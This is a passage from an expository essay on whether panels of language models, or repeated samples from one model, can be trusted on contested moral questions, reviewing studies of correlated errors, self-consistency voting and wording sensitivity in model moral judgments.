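There is still a good case for premise voting. People who enjoy meat have a stake in the conclusion, which may distort their judgment of it more than their judgment of how farmers respond to falling sales. With a premise vote, a group can also ask different people about different premises. Economists could judge the effects of buying meat, while a broader group could judge whether the suffering is justified. And if the group later discovers that one premise is false, it knows which decisions to reconsider.

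These advantages shrink if voters know which conclusion the premises support. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that someone who rejects the conclusion can vote against a premise they believe. Even sincere voters may find a premise less convincing once they see what follows from it. Voting on the conclusion removes voters' incentive to misreport their views on the premises, but it lets them rely on bad reasons without anyone noticing.

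Premise voting therefore makes the most sense for the factual parts of a moral argument, provided that people accept how those parts bear on the conclusion. For the rest, it seems better to ask people about both the premises and the conclusion and compare the results. If most people accept an argument's premises but reject its conclusion, the votes can't show whether they are wrong about the conclusion or have missed a flaw in a premise.

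### Combining the reasoning of language models

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can compare the steps as well as the answers. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, had four small open models each answer every question three times. Another model turned each of the twelve arguments into a graph linking every step to the steps it relied on. The researchers then merged steps with the same meaning and gave each one a weight.

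The weight of a factual step is the share of arguments that contain it. For a step that the models inferred from others, the researchers multiply this share by the average weight of the step's premises. If different arguments use different premises for the step, they use the best-supported set. For example, if 8 of the 12 arguments contain a step whose best-supported premises have an average weight of 0.5, its weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The researchers select the answer with the highest weight.

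This isn't a premise-based procedure, because it doesn't settle each premise by majority vote and then infer the answer from the results. Applying the method to Ana, Ben and Cleo shows the difference. Two of the three accept each premise, so each premise has a weight of 2/3. Only Ana accepts the conclusion, so it gets 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Ben and Cleo reject it, each denying a different premise, so each denial has a weight of 1/3 and the rejection gets 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The method breaks ties by majority vote, so it rejects the conclusion, as a conclusion vote would.

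Parulekar and colleagues tested their method on 1,619 questions in law, science, medicine, logic and the interpretation of stories. It gave the right answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same twelve answers. Two methods in which models are given one another's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%. Over three runs, the new method corrected a wrong majority answer 110 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong one 91 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It helped more on the roughly 5% of questions where the vote was tied, getting 49% of them right, compared with 41% for picking one of the tied answers at random.

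The method did best on questions that require expert knowledge, where correct arguments tend to use the same facts and rules. On these questions, it was right and the majority wrong 58 times, and the reverse happened 33 times. It had no advantage on the stories, where correct arguments had fewer steps in common.

Moral arguments may be more like the stories. Suppose six of twelve arguments conclude that an act is wrong, all for the same reason, and the other six conclude that it is permissible, three for one reason and three for another. "Wrong" gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and "permissible" gets 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. But six arguments with the same reason may reflect a popular line of thought in the models' training text, and two separate reasons for a conclusion can be better evidence than one. Parulekar and colleagues warn that a step's weight measures corroboration, not whether anyone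 has verified the step, and that an error common to several models also gains weight.

The graphs may be more useful for showing people where arguments diverge. In one tax case, eight of the twelve arguments wrongly treated Alice as the taxpayer, and the graph showed the correct minority argument and the step where the two sides disagreed. In a study with 18 student volunteers, participants identified the central steps about as accurately with the graphs as with the full arguments or a transcript of a debate between models. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs, compared with 5.1 with the full arguments and 4.4 with the debates. The graphs require the models to process about four times as much text as a simple majority vote does.

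Other researchers combine reasoning in different ways. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a model trained to read several solutions to a mathematics problem and assemble a correct one from their sound steps. On one competition's problems, it reached 50% accuracy, compared with 45% for majority voting and 35% for a single solution. *ReHoPER* (2026) has models predict the final answer after each intermediate question and counts all these predictions as votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes checking the points where lines of reasoning diverge. These methods are designed for questions with known answers. To train a model in the same way to assemble correct moral arguments, a developer would first have to decide which arguments are correct.

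In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) studied how groups of language models reason about value-laden questions without agreed answers, using a measure of group reasoning that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Flechtner concludes that models can support human reasoning on such questions but that the evidence doesn't justify letting them deliberate on their own. The study didn't test for the doctrinal paradox, and there appears to be no published test of it in language models. Such a test would be simple. Researchers could ask each model on a panel about the premises of a moral argument, how they bear on the conclusion, and the conclusion itself, and then count how often the majority answers conflict. They would also need to check whether each model's answers are consistent, because List's calculations assume voters who never contradict themselves. List notes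 that this assumption makes contradictions in the group less likely.

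## Polling several AI models

A panel of models is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Nobody can check directly whether they do on contested moral questions, so the best measurements come from tests with known answers.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out the other questions because any two accurate models agree on most of those by being right.

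When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Part of this similarity comes from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer, and flaws in the test caused at least some of that agreement.

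Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, their estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. The most accurate models may therefore not make the best panel. Their errors may be more alike because they avoid the easy mistakes and mostly miss questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

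This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong always agree. For those, we need the error correlation.

### Nine models worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between errors among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for effective votes, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

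The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 67.5% for the average member and 71.8% for the best member. To estimate how well independent models would have done, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them and measured how often each model made each kind of mistake in each group. Kohli then simulated models that made these mistakes at the same rates but independently of one another. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. That is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's formula gives for nine voters who are each right 67.5% of the time, partly because independent errors would be split between two wrong labels.

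The simulation accounts for all the models doing worse on items that people find hard. That tendency explained only about 7% of the 22-point gap. Some items may be hard for models in ways they aren't for people, and the models would then share errors on those items too.

The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but with independent errors the expected number would have been less than one.

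Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.46 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

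The "correct" label in this test is the majority answer of 100 people. If 51 people chose one label and 49 chose another, and all nine models chose the second, that would count as nine errors, even though the item may have no clear answer. Such items make the models' errors look more correlated. But they can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 votes on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, where the answer key didn't depend on a vote of this kind.

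Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of such language questions, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. People have an advantage on these questions because the answer most people give is counted as correct. A similar test on contested moral questions would measure how far models depart from popular opinion, which may differ from how often they are wrong.

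### Better than the average member

The majority answer of several models can also be less accurate than the best model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

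Manrique and colleagues point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

The same results are a good argument for panels, because someone who doesn't know which model is best may do better with a panel than by picking a single model. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, while the majority scored almost ten points higher and beat 11 of the 15. In Kohli's main test, the majority beat the average member by 4.5 points.

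Identifying the best model requires an answer key. In Kohli's tests, the best model was Qwen3-32B on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another set with the same three labels. If the ranking can change that easily, success on factual questions is a poor guide to which model best judges factory farming.

A developer who has enough questions with known answers can combine models' answers more accurately than by taking a simple majority. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of events that people had bet on in an online prediction market. Douven used 160 older questions to fit formulas for combining the models' estimates, then tested the formulas on 94 newer questions. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of any single model, and more accurate than simple averages and medians. The newer questions were all resolved after the models'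 training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Fitting the formulas required a record of how the 160 older questions had turned out, and there is no such record for contested moral questions.

### How often models agree on moral questions

Researchers can measure how often models agree with one another and with people even without an answer key. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short moral questions, such as whether an excuse is reasonable or an action is wrong. Three people from a pool of five judged each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the people's majority answer on 88% to 89% of the questions. Pairs of these models agreed with each other 91% of the time on average, and pairs of people agreed 88% of the time. Four smaller open models matched the people's majority on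 79% to 86% of the questions.

The models and people often gave different reasons for the same answer. One question asked whether someone should pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse was "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected it, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. When judging everyday actions, participants could choose several moral principles as their reasons. On average, the principles that two people both chose made up 42% of those that either chose. This overlap was 69% between two of the three leading models, and 35% between a person and a model. The models therefore resembled one another much more closely than people did, in their reasons as well as their verdicts.

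*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement among ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The researchers turned 3,000 Reddit posts, most of them requests for advice, into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. Each action expressed a different value from a list of ten that included security, tradition, power and benevolence. They then calculated how often each model chose each value. The correlation between any two models' frequencies was between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 Americans, the correlations between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

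These correlations don't show that the models gave the same answers. Two models could each choose benevolence in 30% of the questions that offered it and have identical profiles, even if they chose it in different questions. Each person answered only about 107 scenario questions, while most models answered all 15,000, so the people's profiles were much less precise and some of the variation between people must be chance. When the researchers repeated a few questions, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Averaging over all 47 people removes much of this noise, and their average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average.

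The options could also have pushed the models towards the same values. In one example, a parent is upset that an ex-partner will introduce their son to a new girlfriend. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, and another is to "use your position as a parent" to insist on being consulted. Someone could choose the meeting because it is more sensible advice, without objecting to power in general.

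### Where people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared questions on which people agree with questions on which they don't, which neither of these two studies did. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments from forum users. For each dilemma, the researchers asked ten models for as many judgments as people had given, then compared how often the people and the models judged the behaviour acceptable.

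The models' verdicts split in similar proportions to people's when people largely agreed, but the gap grew as people disagreed more. On the most divisive dilemmas, a panel of all ten models differed from people by about 30 percentage points on average. For example, the panel would split 80 to 20 where people split 50 to 50. Models often gave nearly the same verdict every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Someone who saw only the models' votes could easily think these dilemmas were clear-cut.

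Across all the dilemmas, the average gap was 22 points for the panel and 23 for the best single model, so combining models barely helped to reproduce the range of human opinion. The models could still be right to take a firm side, since an even split among people doesn't show that the two sides are equally strong. But the data can't show that the models are right, and the panel's 80 to 20 split may come from a leaning all its members share.

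In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five leading models judged 100 moral dilemmas and were unanimous on 79. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78 across all 100 dilemmas and 0.08 on the 21 that divided the models. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The contrast partly results from how the scenarios were chosen. A scenario counted as disputed only if at least one of the five models dissented. Even a four-to-one vote has just six agreeing pairs of models out of ten, so agreement on these scenarios had to be low. The average was 5.4 pairs, about what fifteen four-to-one votes and six three-to-two votes would give. When Madur turned on the models' reasoning mode, the average rose to 6.7. Some of that rise could be chance, because Madur had selected these scenarios for their low agreement the first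 time.

Madur observes that moral philosophers already treat most of the 21 disputed scenarios as contested, which suggests that models tend to split on some of the same questions as philosophers. Russo and colleagues' results suggest that models can also largely agree on questions that divide ordinary people. On those questions, a nearly unanimous panel is the hardest to interpret.

### What agreement shows about error

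High agreement among models could mean that they are nearly always right or that they make the same mistakes. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions with the same competence *p* and an error correlation of ρ. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$1-2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

The 91% agreement among Machidon and colleagues' three leading models fits all of these possibilities:

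| Competence of each model | Error correlation | Effective votes from nine such models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.2 |

If we trust the majority answers people gave, the models' competence on those questions is about 0.89, so their errors are strongly correlated. Otherwise, we can't tell whether the models amount to nearly six excellent votes or little more than one poor vote.

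Suppose nine models vote six to three that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. If their errors are independent and each model has a competence of 0.6, the odds that the majority is right are 3.4 to 1. The odds fall to about 1.2 to 1 if the error correlation is 0.39, as in Kohli's test, and the models' competence varies from question to question around an average of 0.6, as in Ladha and Berg's urn model. A single model's vote would give odds of 1.5 to 1, which makes it stronger evidence than the divided panel. A unanimous panel would give odds of about 2.8 to 1, compared with 38 to 1 if errors were independent. Nobody knows the actual correlation or competence on such a question.

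### Estimating reliability from the consensus

A panel could give more weight to its more reliable members if it could identify them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, developed a method for doing this without an answer key. They used 42,501 moral dilemmas from Reddit, which GPT-4o-mini had summarised in neutral language. Four models then scored each dilemma between 0 (unacceptable) and 1 (acceptable) under each of five moral outlooks: justice, virtue, deontology (which focuses on duties), utilitarianism and common sense. A second experiment added a fifth model.

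The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" under each outlook. Each model's scores follow one bell curve when the label is "acceptable" and another when it is "unacceptable", with both curves cut off at 0 and 1. A reliable model has a high average score for acceptable behaviour, a low one for unacceptable behaviour, and little spread around either average.

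Neither the labels nor the curves are known at the start, so the method estimates them in turn. It begins with rough guesses, placing the averages near 1 and 0. It then uses Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability γ that a label is "acceptable", given all the models' scores:

$$\gamma=\frac{\pi\prod_m f_{1,m}(a_m)}{\pi\prod_m f_{1,m}(a_m)+(1-\pi)\prod_m f_{0,m}(a_m)}$$

Here π is the probability of "acceptable" before seeing the scores, *a*ₘ is model *m*'s score, and *f*₁,ₘ and *f*₀,ₘ are the heights of its two curves at that score. Next, the method recalculates each model's average score for acceptable behaviour, weighting each dilemma by γ, and its average for unacceptable behaviour, weighting each by 1 − γ. It updates the spreads in the same way. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

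In the four-model experiment, GPT-4o-mini had averages of 0.66 and 0.42, compared with 0.53 and 0.40 for the older Llama-2-13B. With these curves, a score of 0.3 from GPT-4o-mini divides the odds of "acceptable" by about 30, compared with only about 2.5 for the same score from Llama. GPT-4o-mini therefore has much more influence over the result.

To test their method, Yuan and colleagues added an imaginary model that gave every dilemma a random score of 0 or 1. When they averaged the scores, the random model agreed with the group's verdict more than any real model did. Their own method gave the random model little weight, which is an advantage over averaging because it stops a noisy model from distorting the result.

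However, the method can't detect an error that most of the models share. The formula multiplies the models' curves together, which assumes that their scores are independent once the hidden label is fixed. If three of the four models have learned to disapprove of blunt honesty, their scores will tend to move together. The method will treat their agreement as evidence about the hidden label, rate the three as reliable and discount the fourth, even if the fourth is right. The hidden label is whatever best explains the pattern of scores, which could be a moral fact, a common prejudice or the tone of the summaries.

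Kim and colleagues found the same problem on questions with known answers. When they graded models against one model's answers, less accurate models scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with that model were marked correct. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions that model had got wrong. Kohli also tested an older method, by Dawid and Skene, that estimates reliability from patterns of agreement. It was right 70.7% of the time on the main test, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

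Yuan and colleagues aim for "coherence over correctness" and don't claim to have found moral truth. They acknowledge that, without an answer key, it is unclear what would make one consensus better than another. They also adjusted how Llama represents the words for two moral outlooks, to bring its verdicts closer to the consensus. On deontology, its agreement rose from 38 to 59 on a 100-point scale. They suggest that such an improvement is a sign of coherent moral knowledge in the consensus, but a model can also learn a consistent prejudice. Once developers have trained a dissenting model to agree with the others, its agreement no longer independently supports their view.

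### Why models agree

Models may agree on moral questions because they learned from much of the same text. Russo et al. and Huang et al. both warn that models may have been trained on the Reddit discussions from which the dilemmas were taken. Russo et al. had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only the 7% that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum, but a model could still have learned the forum's general attitudes.

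*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) describes a test, in nine languages, of whether models pick up different moral outlooks from text in different languages. The models rated moral stories, some of which involved matters that depend on a country's institutions. Their ratings differed between languages no more for these stories than for the others. So the models don't seem to have picked up a separate outlook on such matters from each language. Their common outlook could still come from English text, which makes up much of many models' training data, or from later stages of training.

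Those later stages, in which developers train models to give answers that people or other models rate as helpful and harmless, could also explain the agreement. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity between American and Chinese models to this training, but they didn't test models without it. Madur notes that the five companies used different training methods, yet their models agreed on most scenarios. Different methods may still reward the same cautious, considerate answers.

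Models might instead agree because they recognise the same good reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models wrote their own lists for 100 of these dilemmas, they included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In another set of 100, points listed only by the models outnumbered those listed only by the philosophers by more than two to one.

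This is good evidence that models can identify relevant considerations, but it doesn't explain why they reach the same verdicts. Four much smaller models did almost as well, covering 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, so the task may require little more than familiarity with common moral concerns. People who disagree about eating meat can often list the same considerations and still weigh them differently. In Machidon and colleagues' results, the models' reasons also overlapped much more with one another's than with people's, which would be hard to explain if the models agreed only because they had good reasons.

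Disguising familiar questions can help separate memory from reasoning. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares a well-known logic puzzle with a disguised version that has the same structure. Models in reasoning mode largely agreed on the familiar puzzle even when they couldn't see one another's answers, which suggests they had recalled the solution. They also largely agreed on the disguised version, but most were wrong. So even when models can't recall an answer, they may agree because they share a flaw in how they reason. Researchers could disguise well-known moral dilemmas in the same way, but they would have no answer key to check whether the models' shared answer was right.

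Other experiments could help explain why models agree. If models trained on separate collections of text, but otherwise in the same way, agreed much less than current models do, shared text would be an important cause. If models agreed much more after learning from people's ratings than before, that training would be a cause. And models that grasp good reasons should change their verdicts together when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. In Madur's study, each model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios. But Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

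These explanations can also be true together, because the text that models learn from contains many good moral arguments. Nine models could agree for good reasons and still add little to that text. On contested questions, people also disagree about which facts are relevant. Someone who thinks anim suffering matters little will not be impressed if every model changes its verdict when the animals suffer less.

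## Sampling one model many times

Self-consistency takes a vote among many answers from one model, rather than from a panel of several. A developer writes a prompt that asks the model to reason before it answers, then runs the same prompt many times. The runs differ because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The developer ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

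Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, expecting different valid lines of reasoning to reach the same correct answer and mistakes to lead to different wrong answers. It often improves accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked eight models each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times. Taking the most frequent answer raised the accuracy of the two smallest models from 59% to 63% and from 64% to 69%.

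### What more samples converge on

Each sample from a given model and prompt is an independent draw from the same probabilities. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.4, about 40% of a large number of samples will contain it. The most frequent answer therefore converges on the one the model is most likely to give to that prompt. Voting removes sampling noise, which is the chance that a single run produces a less likely answer, but it doesn't reduce bias, which is a tendency to favour a wrong answer.

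Suppose a model answers a four-option question by choosing one option 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The correct answer might be the favourite or one of the other three. With ties broken at random, the vote is right with these probabilities:

| Samples | Correct answer has probability 0.4 | Correct answer has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
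| 50 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 500 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 |

Voting makes a usually wrong model almost always right in the first case, but removes its small chance of being right in the second. The samples look the same in both cases, with about 40% favouring one option. Over many questions, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

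In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether independent draws can explain why samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer, simulated independent draws with those probabilities, and compared the result with a held-out run. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on a multiple-choice science test and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, so the models' answer probabilities may have varied between prompts, which would explain some of the remaining agreement.

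### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Developers often also treat agreement between samples as a measure of how far to trust the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this practice using 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a graduate computer science course. They had run three sizes of GPT-4.1 fifty times per question on two hard tests, GPQA Diamond (four-option, graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics) and AIME (an American mathematics competition). Across twelve combinations of model, prompting style and test, the rank correlation between the samples' agreement and the majority's correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so a correct answer was more likely when agreement was higher, but not by much.

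Samples from the largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with each other the most, but their agreement was the least informative about whether the answer was correct. On the science questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of entries on the same questions and was wrong in 36% of those. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate overall, so its extra agreement was unwarranted. Newer models have since overtaken it.

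Participants used varying prompts and didn't record exact model versions, so the 48% is specific to these runs. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions. But when Ding reran 48 of the questions with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, and the two models had the same accuracy. In a smaller test of Claude models, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those.

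Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of the 48 questions. This effect could not have shown up in fifty samples that all used the same order.

Voting can also lower accuracy on most questions while raising the average. If a model gives the correct answer 15% of the time but gives a particular wrong answer more often, a large vote will almost always choose the wrong one, and accuracy on that question falls by about 15 points. Accuracy rises by about 55 points on a question where the correct answer is the most common one, at 45%. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found this pattern in two small models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered expected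 accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other, but average accuracy rose from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, respectively.

Bahuguna also tried using agreement among the first few samples to decide which questions needed a full vote, but this was no more accurate than always voting. For the weaker model, the majority answer was right only 29% of the time on the questions with the most agreement, less often than on those with the least. The probability that a model assigned to its answer didn't help either. It was typically just as high for samples that disagreed with the majority, and within a single question, it did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

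### Reasoning and repeated errors

These results come mostly from models that don't reason at length before answering. One might hope that reasoning would make errors less systematic. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode users can turn on and off, so that everything else about the model stays the same. Each model answered questions from five tests eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, this is

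$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if six samples are wrong and split four to two between two answers, *C* is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. Reasoning increased the average *C* in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, *C* rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at questions that each mode got wrong at least twice.

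Concentrated errors are harder to outvote, but reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on the main mathematics test voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, on eight models and five tests, and found no reliable improvement over counting each sample equally.

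Ku's results for the strongest models are less clear. On a recent test of 77 questions, voting corrected neither of GPT-5's two errors. Ku writes that leading models typically repeat a wrong answer in all five samples, so voting can't correct it. But on the larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5's first sample was wrong about 28 times, and voting corrected 18 of those errors without introducing new ones, so most of its errors there were noise.

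### What fifty identical moral verdicts measure

Suppose all fifty samples of a model say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. A standard calculation then gives 95% confidence that the model has less than a 6% chance of giving any other answer to this prompt. This result measures how consistently the model answers. It is evidence about the ethics of eating meat only to the extent that the model's consistent answers to such questions tend to be right, and taking a thousand more samples would not show whether they do.

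The same goes for the 35 to 15 result in the opening example, which seemed to give odds of 3,325 to 1 that the majority was right. The samples are independent only given the model's leaning on this question, and it is uncertain whether that leaning is towards the truth.

Models can also be settled on one answer to one version of a question and settled on the opposite answer to another version. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked who was at fault. They then had another model rewrite the stories in ways meant to preserve the conflict, and separately changed the instructions. The verdict changed this often:

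| Change | GPT-4.1 | Four models together |
|---|---|---|
| None (three identical runs not unanimous) | 4% | 8% |
| Trivial edits, such as a different time of day | 7% | 8% |
| A hint about who is to blame | 12% | 11% |
| A different narrative point of view | 17% | 24% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 21% | 23% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 39% | 23% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three identical runs on 96% of the stories, but its verdict changed 17% of the time when the narrator's point of view changed. Running the original stories repeatedly would have made its verdicts look more stable than they were. The figures for changed instructions come from only 100 of the stories.

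Some of these changes may be reasonable. A narrator who admits to having behaved this way before, for example, gives the model new information. Others are harder to justify. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

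A model's verdict can also depend on whether an option is presented as acting or as doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presented 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one, a friend will put a badly injured deer out of its pain if asked to. In the other, the friend will do so unless someone stops them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Eight models, several of them now old, chose inaction in both versions of 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, with an average of 30%. These dilemmas had been selected as likely to show the effect, and the average was 17% for a random selection from the same pool. Sampled 50 times on each version, a model with a strong enough habit of answering "no" could produce a 50 to 0 vote against killing the deer in the first and a 50 to 0 vote for letting the friend kill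 it in the second.

### Words, order, language and personas

Even the labels on the answer options can affect a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked Llama 2 whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed its apparent preferences.

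More recent models have similar problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, and varied the order and labels of the answers. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards the word "yes" or "no". But when the answers were labeled A and B, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether the question was about approving or opposing.

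These effects were largest on dilemmas where a model rated the two options nearly equally. When it rated one option much higher, its answers barely changed. Reasoning reduced only some of the effects.

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas, separately varying the language of the dilemma and the language of the model's written reasoning between English and Chinese. The reasoning language accounted for about twice as much variation in the models' moral judgments as the dilemma's language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the effect of morally loaded words on judgments also varies by language.

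Developers can also tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, called a *persona*. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that earlier studies found political and cultural personas can significantly shift models' moral decisions. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tested GPT-4o on self-driving car dilemmas. By default, the model favoured sparing people of higher social status, but a "progressive" persona reversed that preference.

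People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, as the experiments on philosophers showed. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether models are more easily swayed than people. Either way, an irrelevant detail that is the same in every sample pushes all the verdicts in the same direction.

### Sampling over wordings

One remedy is to vary the wording as well as the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Suppose a model always calls eating this meat wrong under 70% of reasonable wordings and always calls it permissible under the other 30%. Fifty samples of one wording will all give the same verdict. One sample of each of fifty wordings will split about 35 to 15, which represents the model much more accurately.

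The benefit is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the probability that the model answers "wrong" under a given wording, and let σ² be the variance of *q* across wordings. If a developer picks *m* wordings at random and samples each one *r* times, the share of "wrong" answers has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]}{mr}$$

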